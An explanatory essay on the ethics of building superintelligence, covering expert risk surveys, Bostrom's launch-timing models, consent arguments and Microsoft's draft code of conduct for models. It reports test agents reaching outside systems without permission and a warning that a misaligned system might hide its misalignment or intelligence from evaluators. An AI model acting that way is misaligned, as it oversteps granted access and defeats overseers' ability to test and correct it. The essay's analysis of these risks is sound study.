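# Whether to pursue artificial general intelligence that may lead to superintelligence, and whether a code of conduct for AI researchers can work

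## What are AGI and superintelligence, and what is a code of conduct?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and some of the people doing this work believe it could lead to a superintelligence that nobody can control. This raises the questions of whether it is morally acceptable to keep developing general AI and whether rules that researchers set for themselves could restrain the work. Such rules usually take the form of a code of conduct, a written statement of how members of a profession, field or organisation must or should act.

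Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it, while 5.9% thought superintelligence had already arrived. The sample is small, but respondents disagreed about whether AGI exists even when given the same definition.

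### From AGI to superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of runaway machine intelligence in 1965 (quoted in Müller 2020, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

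Unlike AGI, Good's machine is superhuman from the start. AGI could lead to such a machine through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress may speed itself up. Human researchers already improve AI. A system that can do most intellectual work as well as they can should be able to do the same, and a company could run many copies of it at once. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, which nobody knows. If the difficulty grows faster than the systems' ability, progress could settle back to an ordinary pace. Experiments would also still take computing power and time, however intelligent the systems became.

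In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents thought AI systems could already improve themselves in this way, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Müller notes that how quickly a superintelligence emerges would significantly affect how hard it is to control. A slow rise would give people time to find and correct faults.

### The argument for risk

The case that superintelligence endangers humanity has three premises:

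1. Such a machine is possible.
2. It may come soon.
3. Its goals may diverge from ours unless alignment succeeds, alignment being the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

Critics of the claim that superintelligence is possible mostly attack the idea of intelligence behind it. Müller observes that Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on the subject, seem to assume that intelligence is a single scale on which every agent has a place, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, a system could be far ahead of people in mathematics and well behind them in something else, and it becomes unclear what "ever more intelligent machines" means. This objection weakens Good's argument more than it weakens the worry about control, because a system would not have to lead in everything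 to be dangerous, and a large lead in hacking and planning might be enough.

The longest series of expert forecasts on timing comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the newest round, gives the answers as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the round of December 2024, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. The expected wait thus fell from 45 years to 18. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the answers to two fairly similar questions are 56 years apart, though differences in definition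 and framing may explain part of the gap.

The main reason to doubt that AGI is near is that today's methods may not be enough to reach it. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Timing affects the argument's urgency more than its substance. A superintelligence built in 2098 would need aligning just as much as one built in 2042, but people would have had more time to learn how.

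A tradition in ethics going back to Kant challenges the premise about goals. As Müller describes it, greater rationality brings a better understanding of what is moral and a better ability to act on it, so a superintelligence would tend towards benevolence. Bostrom defends the contrary view, called the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence and its goals are independent of each other. Even if Bostrom is right, it follows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. Much of the practical disagreement is about whether the ways companies actually train AI would produce them. One reason for concern is that goals are hard to state well. Müller compares the problem to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

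### How likely is a catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. The newest large set of expert estimates again comes from the AI Impacts survey. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a sizeable minority of high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. Across three pooled versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

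Individual researchers have also warned publicly of human extinction or loss of control. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the same week, gave no percentage but wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

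These figures are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's 10% covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey's 10% also includes permanent disempowerment and has no such deadline. Someone who accepted Hubinger's number would have to answer the survey question with at least 10%.

The estimates, such as a figure of 10%, express how strongly people believe something. None is a measured frequency, because nobody can count the civilisations that built a superintelligence and see how many survived, the way an insurer can count houses and fires. The answers also depend on who replies. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train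 the most capable general AI models, because those companies now publish less at those venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

To make such judgments more rigorous, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific numerical predictions and scores them over time. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek on Insider.gr, calls this the best effort its writers know of. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A good record on short-range questions is some reason to listen to a forecaster, but it is weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event, and no one could score a correct forecast of extinction. The estimates can therefore show that concern is common among people who know the technology, but not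 whether the risk is closer to 2% or 25%. Müller adds that a risk with such a large impact deserves discussion even from people who think it very unlikely.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Much of this argument is decades old, but in 2026 the situation changed, partly because of the technology. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had become reliable enough for some companies to use for market research and contract negotiations, and AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it might mark the start of the AGI era, Insider.gr reported.

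Over the summer, OpenAI and other developers had also disclosed that AI agents under test had reached outside systems without permission. These incidents are evidence that an agent may pursue an assigned goal by means nobody approved. None of the agents was superintelligent, so the incidents are not evidence about superintelligence, but they were a concrete example of the worry about control. Within weeks, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower AI development.

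### Kinds of code

In *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, Paula Boddington (2017) bases the case for a professional code on an imbalance of power. Professionals have skills and knowledge that their clients and the public lack, which leaves those people vulnerable, and a code is meant to limit the misuse of that advantage. The imbalance is unusually wide in AI because a developer's decisions could affect people who never hired it or used its products.

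Codes with nearly identical wording can differ in how they are enforced. An aspirational code sets out ideals and relies on conscience and reputation. A disciplinary code has a body that can hear complaints and punish members, for instance by suspending or expelling them. Breaching a code backed by law can lead to a fine or the loss of a licence. Boddington argues that a code works only with adequate backing from institutions and society, and that some codes make a situation worse. Müller describes one way this might happen, which he calls "ethics washing", where businesses talk about ethics to preserve a good public image but continue as before. A code used in that way could make stronger rules look unnecessary.

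In AI, "code of conduct" can mean either a code for how researchers should behave or a code for how an AI model should behave, which its developer then tries to train it to follow. Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, published a 37-page draft of a code for models on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic has had a document of this kind for its Claude models for years.

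The difference between a code for researchers and a code for models matters morally because a researcher can understand a rule and refuse a project. A code for models assumes that somebody will build the model, and it protects people only if training succeeds in making the model follow it, which is the alignment problem. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, Microsoft calls its draft a "north star" and acknowledges that written objectives alone cannot ensure alignment.

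### Five questions for judging a code

Five questions help to tell a code that could restrain somebody from one that could not:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What does it forbid?
3. How would anyone notice a breach?
4. What follows a breach?
5. What does obeying it cost?

Microsoft's draft, for example, applies to the company's own MAI models and, through them, to the teams that train them. It does not bind other developers.

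Its prohibitions are fairly specific. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists "Absolute Constraints" that bar models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyberoperations and mass surveillance, among other things. Another set, the "Human Control Requirements", requires models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not set goals on their own initiative, extend their own access or hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Businesses and users can adjust a model's behaviour in other respects but cannot override either set.

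To detect breaches, Microsoft plans safety evaluations and reviews before and after release. Its first test method covers 15 behaviours, which it splits into smaller features that a grader can score, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One scenario checks whether a model stops a file transfer without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. The published examples are conversations that one of Microsoft's own models generated. This is a modest start, because conversations may reveal little about how an agent behaves over a long task with access to real systems, and because Microsoft designs the tests for its own models.

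There is less detail about consequences. Microsoft's draft treats any violation by a model as a failure, and the company's stated remedy is more evaluation, testing and iteration. Nobody can fine or expel a model, so any effective penalty would have to fall on the people who trained or released it.

Microsoft says it would give up some capability, generality or autonomy to keep its models under human control. In its consultation, it also asks how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary constraints, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. In NDTV Profit's view, the practical test will be whether the constraints hold under commercial and competitive pressure. Microsoft does not plan to use the code to guide model development before 2027, so nobody has yet seen it make that sacrifice.

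## Do the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk?

The strongest case for building superintelligence is that it might prevent many of the deaths that happen now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. An aligned superintelligence might cure those diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since we are all on course to die within decades anyway.

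He argues from a person-affecting view, which judges an act by what it does to people who exist now, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. In practice, his calculations cover people alive today. He does not claim this view is correct. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he called it a possible component of a more complicated view and said it was worth working out on its own.

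### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks the comparison some critics make to Russian roulette is misleading, because someone who refuses to play is safe. Without surgery, the patient may live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill her at once, but if it works she gains many years in better health. She would want to know how dangerous the operation is, how much life it would add and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

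Bostrom's first model only compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average.

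Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives the longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀),

where:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%);
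- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%);
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence;
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Higher quality of life can partly make up for fewer years. If success gave people 60 years, each twice as good as a year now, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom has told critics that the 97% figure is only the risk below which launching lengthens expected life under these assumptions, and that he does not mean such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer.

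### How long to wait

Suppose that a launch today would carry a risk P₀ and that safety research reduces the risk at a constant rate r. After t years the risk is P = P₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile people die at the rate m₀. Somebody alive today benefits from a launch at time t only if she survives until then, which has a probability of e^(−m₀t), and if the launch succeeds, which has a probability of 1 − P. Ignoring the years she lives before the launch, her prospects are proportional to

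e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P).

Waiting slightly longer has two effects. Her chance of being alive shrinks at the rate m₀. The chance of a successful launch grows, because P falls by rP a year, and as a proportion of the existing chance this growth is rP/(1 − P). Waiting pays for as long as the growth is faster than the shrinkage. It stops paying when

P/(1 − P) = m₀/r.

With m₀ at 2.5% and r at 10%, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes ln(2.5)/0.1, or about 9 years.

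Bostrom's appendix also counts the years people live before the launch. Expected remaining life is then

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P)/m₁.

The first term covers the years before launch and the second covers the years after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The shorter rule rearranges to P = m₀/(m₀ + r), so the two formulas differ only by m₁, which is tiny compared with m₀. Bostrom also treats 10% as the proportion by which the risk falls over a whole year, which makes r about 10.5%. His wait comes to 9.4 years.

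By then the risk is about 19%, and expected remaining life, counted from today, is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately and 40 for never launching. But about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. If research removes most of the risk within a year or two, there is no need to wait longer, and if it removes hardly any, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. A lower starting risk also favours launching earlier. The AI Impacts survey's median for extinction or permanent disempowerment is 10%, which is below the 19% threshold. With that starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best choice in this model is to launch immediately.

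### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then changes how he values the years gained. The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% starting risk, falling 10% a year | 50% starting risk, falling 10% a year | 50% starting risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
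| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years greatly reduces the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people expect now are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the current one, instead of 35 times as much. In the first model, this lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

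A better quality of life instead favors an earlier launch. It can even reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people dislike waiting for a much better life. The last row reflects that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility curve on which each additional year adds less than the one before.

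Bostrom concludes that such changes alter the answer somewhat but don't reverse it. That is fair for the middle column, where the wait stays between about 7 and 11 years, but much less convincing when safety progress is slow, because the best choice then ranges from launching now to waiting 29 years. The rate of progress, like the starting risk, is a guess.

### A fast approach and a short pause

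The rate of safety progress has been constant so far, but Bostrom thinks it would jump once AGI existed. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Afterwards they could examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects this "safety windfall" to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

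In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for just under four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, when the risk is down to about 20%. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years. The launch then comes five years earlier, but at a risk of about 26%.

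Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the example, being swift means that everyone accepts six more percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for five years in which fewer people die of ordinary causes.

The strategy also depends on the windfall, and the 70% and 25% rates are Bostrom's assumptions. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom gives a reason to doubt them in *Full speed ahead!*, warning that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence. If so, studying the real system would help less than Bostrom expects, and some of the apparent progress could be false.

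Bostrom models a version with imperfect tests, in which nobody knows the true risk when AGI arrives and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. They would also need time, and he puts any one developer's current lead at a small number of months, much shorter than a pause of 1.3 years.

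### If future generations count

On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count. The deaths of individuals while the world waits are still bad, but they do not end humanity's future, so the waiting rule should use the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from something other than AI instead of 2.5%. If that chance is 0.1%, the time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, this takes about 39 years.

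The two views therefore conflict even when every estimate about AI is the same. Waiting 39 years instead of 9 raises humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from about 79% to 95%. But at the death rate Bostrom assumes, more than 60% of the people now alive would die before the later launch.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) derived the waiting rule for humanity as a whole, using the same example of a 0.1% background risk and 10% yearly progress. The result is sensitive to the background risk. If that risk is 1% a year, the acceptable AI risk is about 9% and the wait is 17 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

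Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear war and puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% would launch a superintelligence at a 9% AI risk, even though humanity would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 15% to 5% could make matters worse, because it might persuade this government to launch the system.

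Bostrom wrote one of the best-known arguments for patience. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concerns the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled space. Extinction would lose all of those lives, while each year of delay loses only some of them. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom's own summary is that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. His new paper reaches a different conclusion, mainly because he now counts different people. The change shocked Haggstrom, though he notes that Bostrom still thinks AI could well cause human extinction.

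Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) weighs extinction risk against economic growth. As Bostrom describes it, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how the acceptable risk depends on how much well-being people gain as they get richer. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times a year's income. Running the AI is worthwhile until they value a year of life at ten times a year's income, because a 1% chance of losing that much cancels out a 10% rise in income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people reach this point after 40 years, when they are about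 55 times as rich and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they reach it after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

Higher incomes alone are therefore a weak reason to accept a large risk, unless people who are already rich still benefit a lot from more money. Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also reduces mortality. The planner is then weighing the lives AI could extend against the lives it could end, and the case for accepting the risk depends on life extension, as Bostrom's does.

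### Would AI successors be valuable in themselves?

A more radical argument treats human extinction as less of a loss. Haggstrom mentions "AI successionists", who want AI to replace humanity. The case for their view is that the things that make a life valuable, such as experience, understanding or achievement, do not depend on biology. If AI systems could have more of these things than people do, a universe full of AI might be better than one full of humans.

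The possibility of valuable AI minds is not enough to support the argument. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and a superintelligence that killed its makers might have none. It might also fill the universe with something worthless. Even if its life were valuable, humans and AI could perhaps share the future without anyone dying.

On an impersonal view, successionists have a further reason to wait. A delay of a few decades would take up very little of a future that could last billions of years, and it would give researchers time to find out which AI systems, if any, are conscious. On a person-affecting view, creating AI successors cannot compensate for killing people, because the successors will exist only if somebody chooses to build them. Bostrom does not use the successionist argument, and he sets aside the moral status of digital minds.

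### Would the benefits arrive?

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could bring radical life extension. If the chance of this is only one in ten, and a successful launch otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they already expect, then average remaining life after success is 176 years. The highest acceptable risk in the first model is still 77%. Scepticism about life extension does little to weaken the model by itself, because even a small chance of a very long life adds many years to the average.

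Doubt about life extension lowers the limit much more when combined with discounting. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3% a year, the same one-in-ten chance lowers it to about 7%, which is below the median risk in the AI Impacts survey. Someone who is doubtful about life extension and moderately impatient would therefore need a very good reason to launch now, such as a large improvement in the quality of life.

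The benefits could also be slow to arrive. A superintelligence might design a treatment quickly, but doctors would still need to test it on people and deliver it to billions. Bostrom makes this point about systems just short of AGI, yet in his main models mortality falls as soon as a launch succeeds. If treatments took 20 years to reach people, the limit would fall only from 97% to 95% without discounting, but from 44% to 21% with it.

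Some of the benefits may not require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI or ordinary medical research could produce effective treatments for ageing, and that this would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is an important omission because the case for hurrying is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to escape an early death.

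People might also survive into a future they would not want. For example, a small group might use an aligned superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's quality weights are always positive, so his models exclude lives worse than death, and Binder leaves out outcomes with vast suffering. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable probability of misalignment.

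### Who gains and who loses?

An average doesn't show who is harmed and who benefits. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model then treats a 96% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 96% of people for the benefit of the other 4%. Most people would find the second deal monstrous. Bostrom has replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but they come from outside the model, which suggests that expected life years are not enough to settle whether a risk is acceptable.

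The gains from success could be unequal too. Suppose that only a tenth of people received life extension and everyone else kept their 40 years. The average would again be 176 years and the limit 77%. But any risk would shorten the expected lives of the nine-tenths who received nothing.

The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health, because the 2.5% death rate in the waiting rule is an average that fits few people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, so by the same rule she should want the AI risk to fall below 1% before a launch, although her chance of dying will rise as she gets older. Someone so ill that her yearly chance of dying is 15% should accept a launch at any AI risk below 60%.

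Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favor launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The argument supports an earlier launch only if the benefits would reach the worst-off.

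On an opposing view, dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. This would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because extra years look unattractive today mainly when they bring illness and loneliness. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who interviewed hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but not that they would risk their remaining time for a chance of much more.

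### What people want besides a long life

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the critic Jan Kulveit objects that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agrees, but thinks that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people alive today and leaves out his own concern for future generations. Bostrom concedes that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he has not done.

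It is unclear how much people care about humanity's distant future. Some participants in the discussion pointed out that birth rates are falling and that governments do little for later generations. One quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Others replied that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste and that most politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

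Even modest concern for future generations would change the result considerably. In the case with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today was 9.4 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected remaining life, they could wait almost 20 years. The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and their life expectancy would still be more than 800 years.

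Haggstrom also worries that policymakers may remember the paper's surgery comparison and forget that Bostrom is only tracing the consequences of one moral view, a restriction Bostrom can use to answer objections. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he accepted in the discussion that people might quote it misleadingly. The comparison also leaves out the patient's consent, which a real surgeon asks for and which matters a great deal to Haggstrom.

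## Who may impose such a risk, and on what conditions?

A common objection to building superintelligence is that even if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, that would not entitle a company to launch it. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post, compares launching AGI without people's consent to forced eye surgery. A short-sighted person might benefit from laser treatment, but if a stranger drugged her and performed it, she would have a serious complaint even if it worked. The post counts the loss of her choice as a harm in itself, though it allows that a low enough risk of extinction and large enough benefits might outweigh that harm. On this view, a launch without consent has to meet a higher standard.

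### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with her two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Like the driver, Altman meant to do people a service, but Häggström thinks a sufficiently capable model might take control of the world or kill everyone.

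He names three differences between the cases:

- The passenger knows that the risk is 1%, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model.
- The AI stakes are far larger on both sides, with a product for many millions of people in place of five minutes and eight billion lives in place of four.
- The driver asks permission, while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

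Häggström thinks all three give the AI company a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The third clearly does. The first is less certain, because an unknown risk is not necessarily a high one. Since nobody can undo a fatal launch, ignorance of the risk is a good reason to hold back, but mainly when waiting would teach us more.

The second difference could point either way. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose 1% of that time on average, or about 146 days, to save five minutes. That loss is about 42,000 times the gain, so she can reject the jump without any theory of rights. In Bostrom's model, however, success is worth much more than what people stand to lose. In a fairer comparison, the taxi would carry two healthy passengers and a dying one who can reach a hospital in time only if the driver jumps. The jump might then save years of life on average, but it would still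 matter whether the healthy passengers agreed.

Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill us all. The taxi example alone cannot support that conclusion. He also needs to show that the risk is too high, that the people who bear it have not consented, and that the burden of proving safety falls on the developers.

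### How much risk is too much?

No one can live without imposing some risk on others. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He would not object to an AI release with a risk of 10⁻³⁰, so the limit on acceptable risk must be somewhere above that.

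Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, named this limit the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*. He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. The acceptable risk can depend on the benefit, since someone might accept a 2% risk to learn what preceded the Big Bang but not to get a better office assistant. Häggström gives no number for his own limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

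A Faust parameter also measures only the risk that one person would accept, so Aaronson's willingness to take a 2% risk of extinction does not commit anyone else to it. For eight billion people, that risk means 160 million expected deaths.

Even if a release has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he will not call the release wrong on that basis alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

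Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives lost sets no natural point at which a risk is small enough to ignore. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If extinction would mean the loss of all those lives, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Some of his estimates for a humanity that settles space are so large that even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives, which would make even crossing a street irresponsible. The same arithmetic can also justify recklessness, because a one-in-a-million chance that superintelligence would save those 10¹⁶ lives counts as saving 10 billion.

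One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but this would let somebody impose a large risk by dividing it into smaller ones. A million separate risks of just under one in a million add up to a 63% chance of disaster. Häggström avoids most of this dispute by leaving future generations out of his argument, since he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. The dispute also matters less for larger risks, such as the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey.

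Dividing a risk into pieces is a practical problem for AI because companies release one model after another. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, the same reasoning makes it acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of getting through n releases safely is 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 35th release. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 35 releases would require a limit of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, for each release.

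This calculation assumes that every release brings a new risk of the same size. But two similar models share most of their dangers, so surviving the first is evidence that the second is safe, and a much more capable model could be more dangerous than all its predecessors. The number 35 shows that a limit on risk has to cover the whole course of development, across all companies, though it is not a forecast. Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, also said that "the risk from present models is low", Common Dreams reported. If he is right on both points, a company could honestly judge each release to be safe enough even though the project it is contributing to is too dangerous.

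### Can eight billion people consent?

In medicine, informed consent lets a single patient veto some treatments, even against the wishes of many other people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. Such a veto cannot work for a technology that affects everyone, because among eight billion people somebody will always refuse. Häggström accepts that a universal veto would have stopped the technological progress that created so much wealth.

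Without a veto, however, nobody has consented individually. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it wrong to call a weaker procedure informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A surgeon can leave out a patient who refuses an operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence cannot exempt people who object from the risk.

Hansson also objects that asking for consent focuses on whether people accept a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. A yes-or-no question about superintelligence would leave out possible alternatives such as a later launch, public ownership, or specialised systems that help with medical research but cannot act on their own.

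Future people cannot consent, since they do not exist yet. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that children would inherit. Future people's inability to consent likewise seems to give no reason to restrict AI. On an impersonal view, their lives still count as part of what is at stake.

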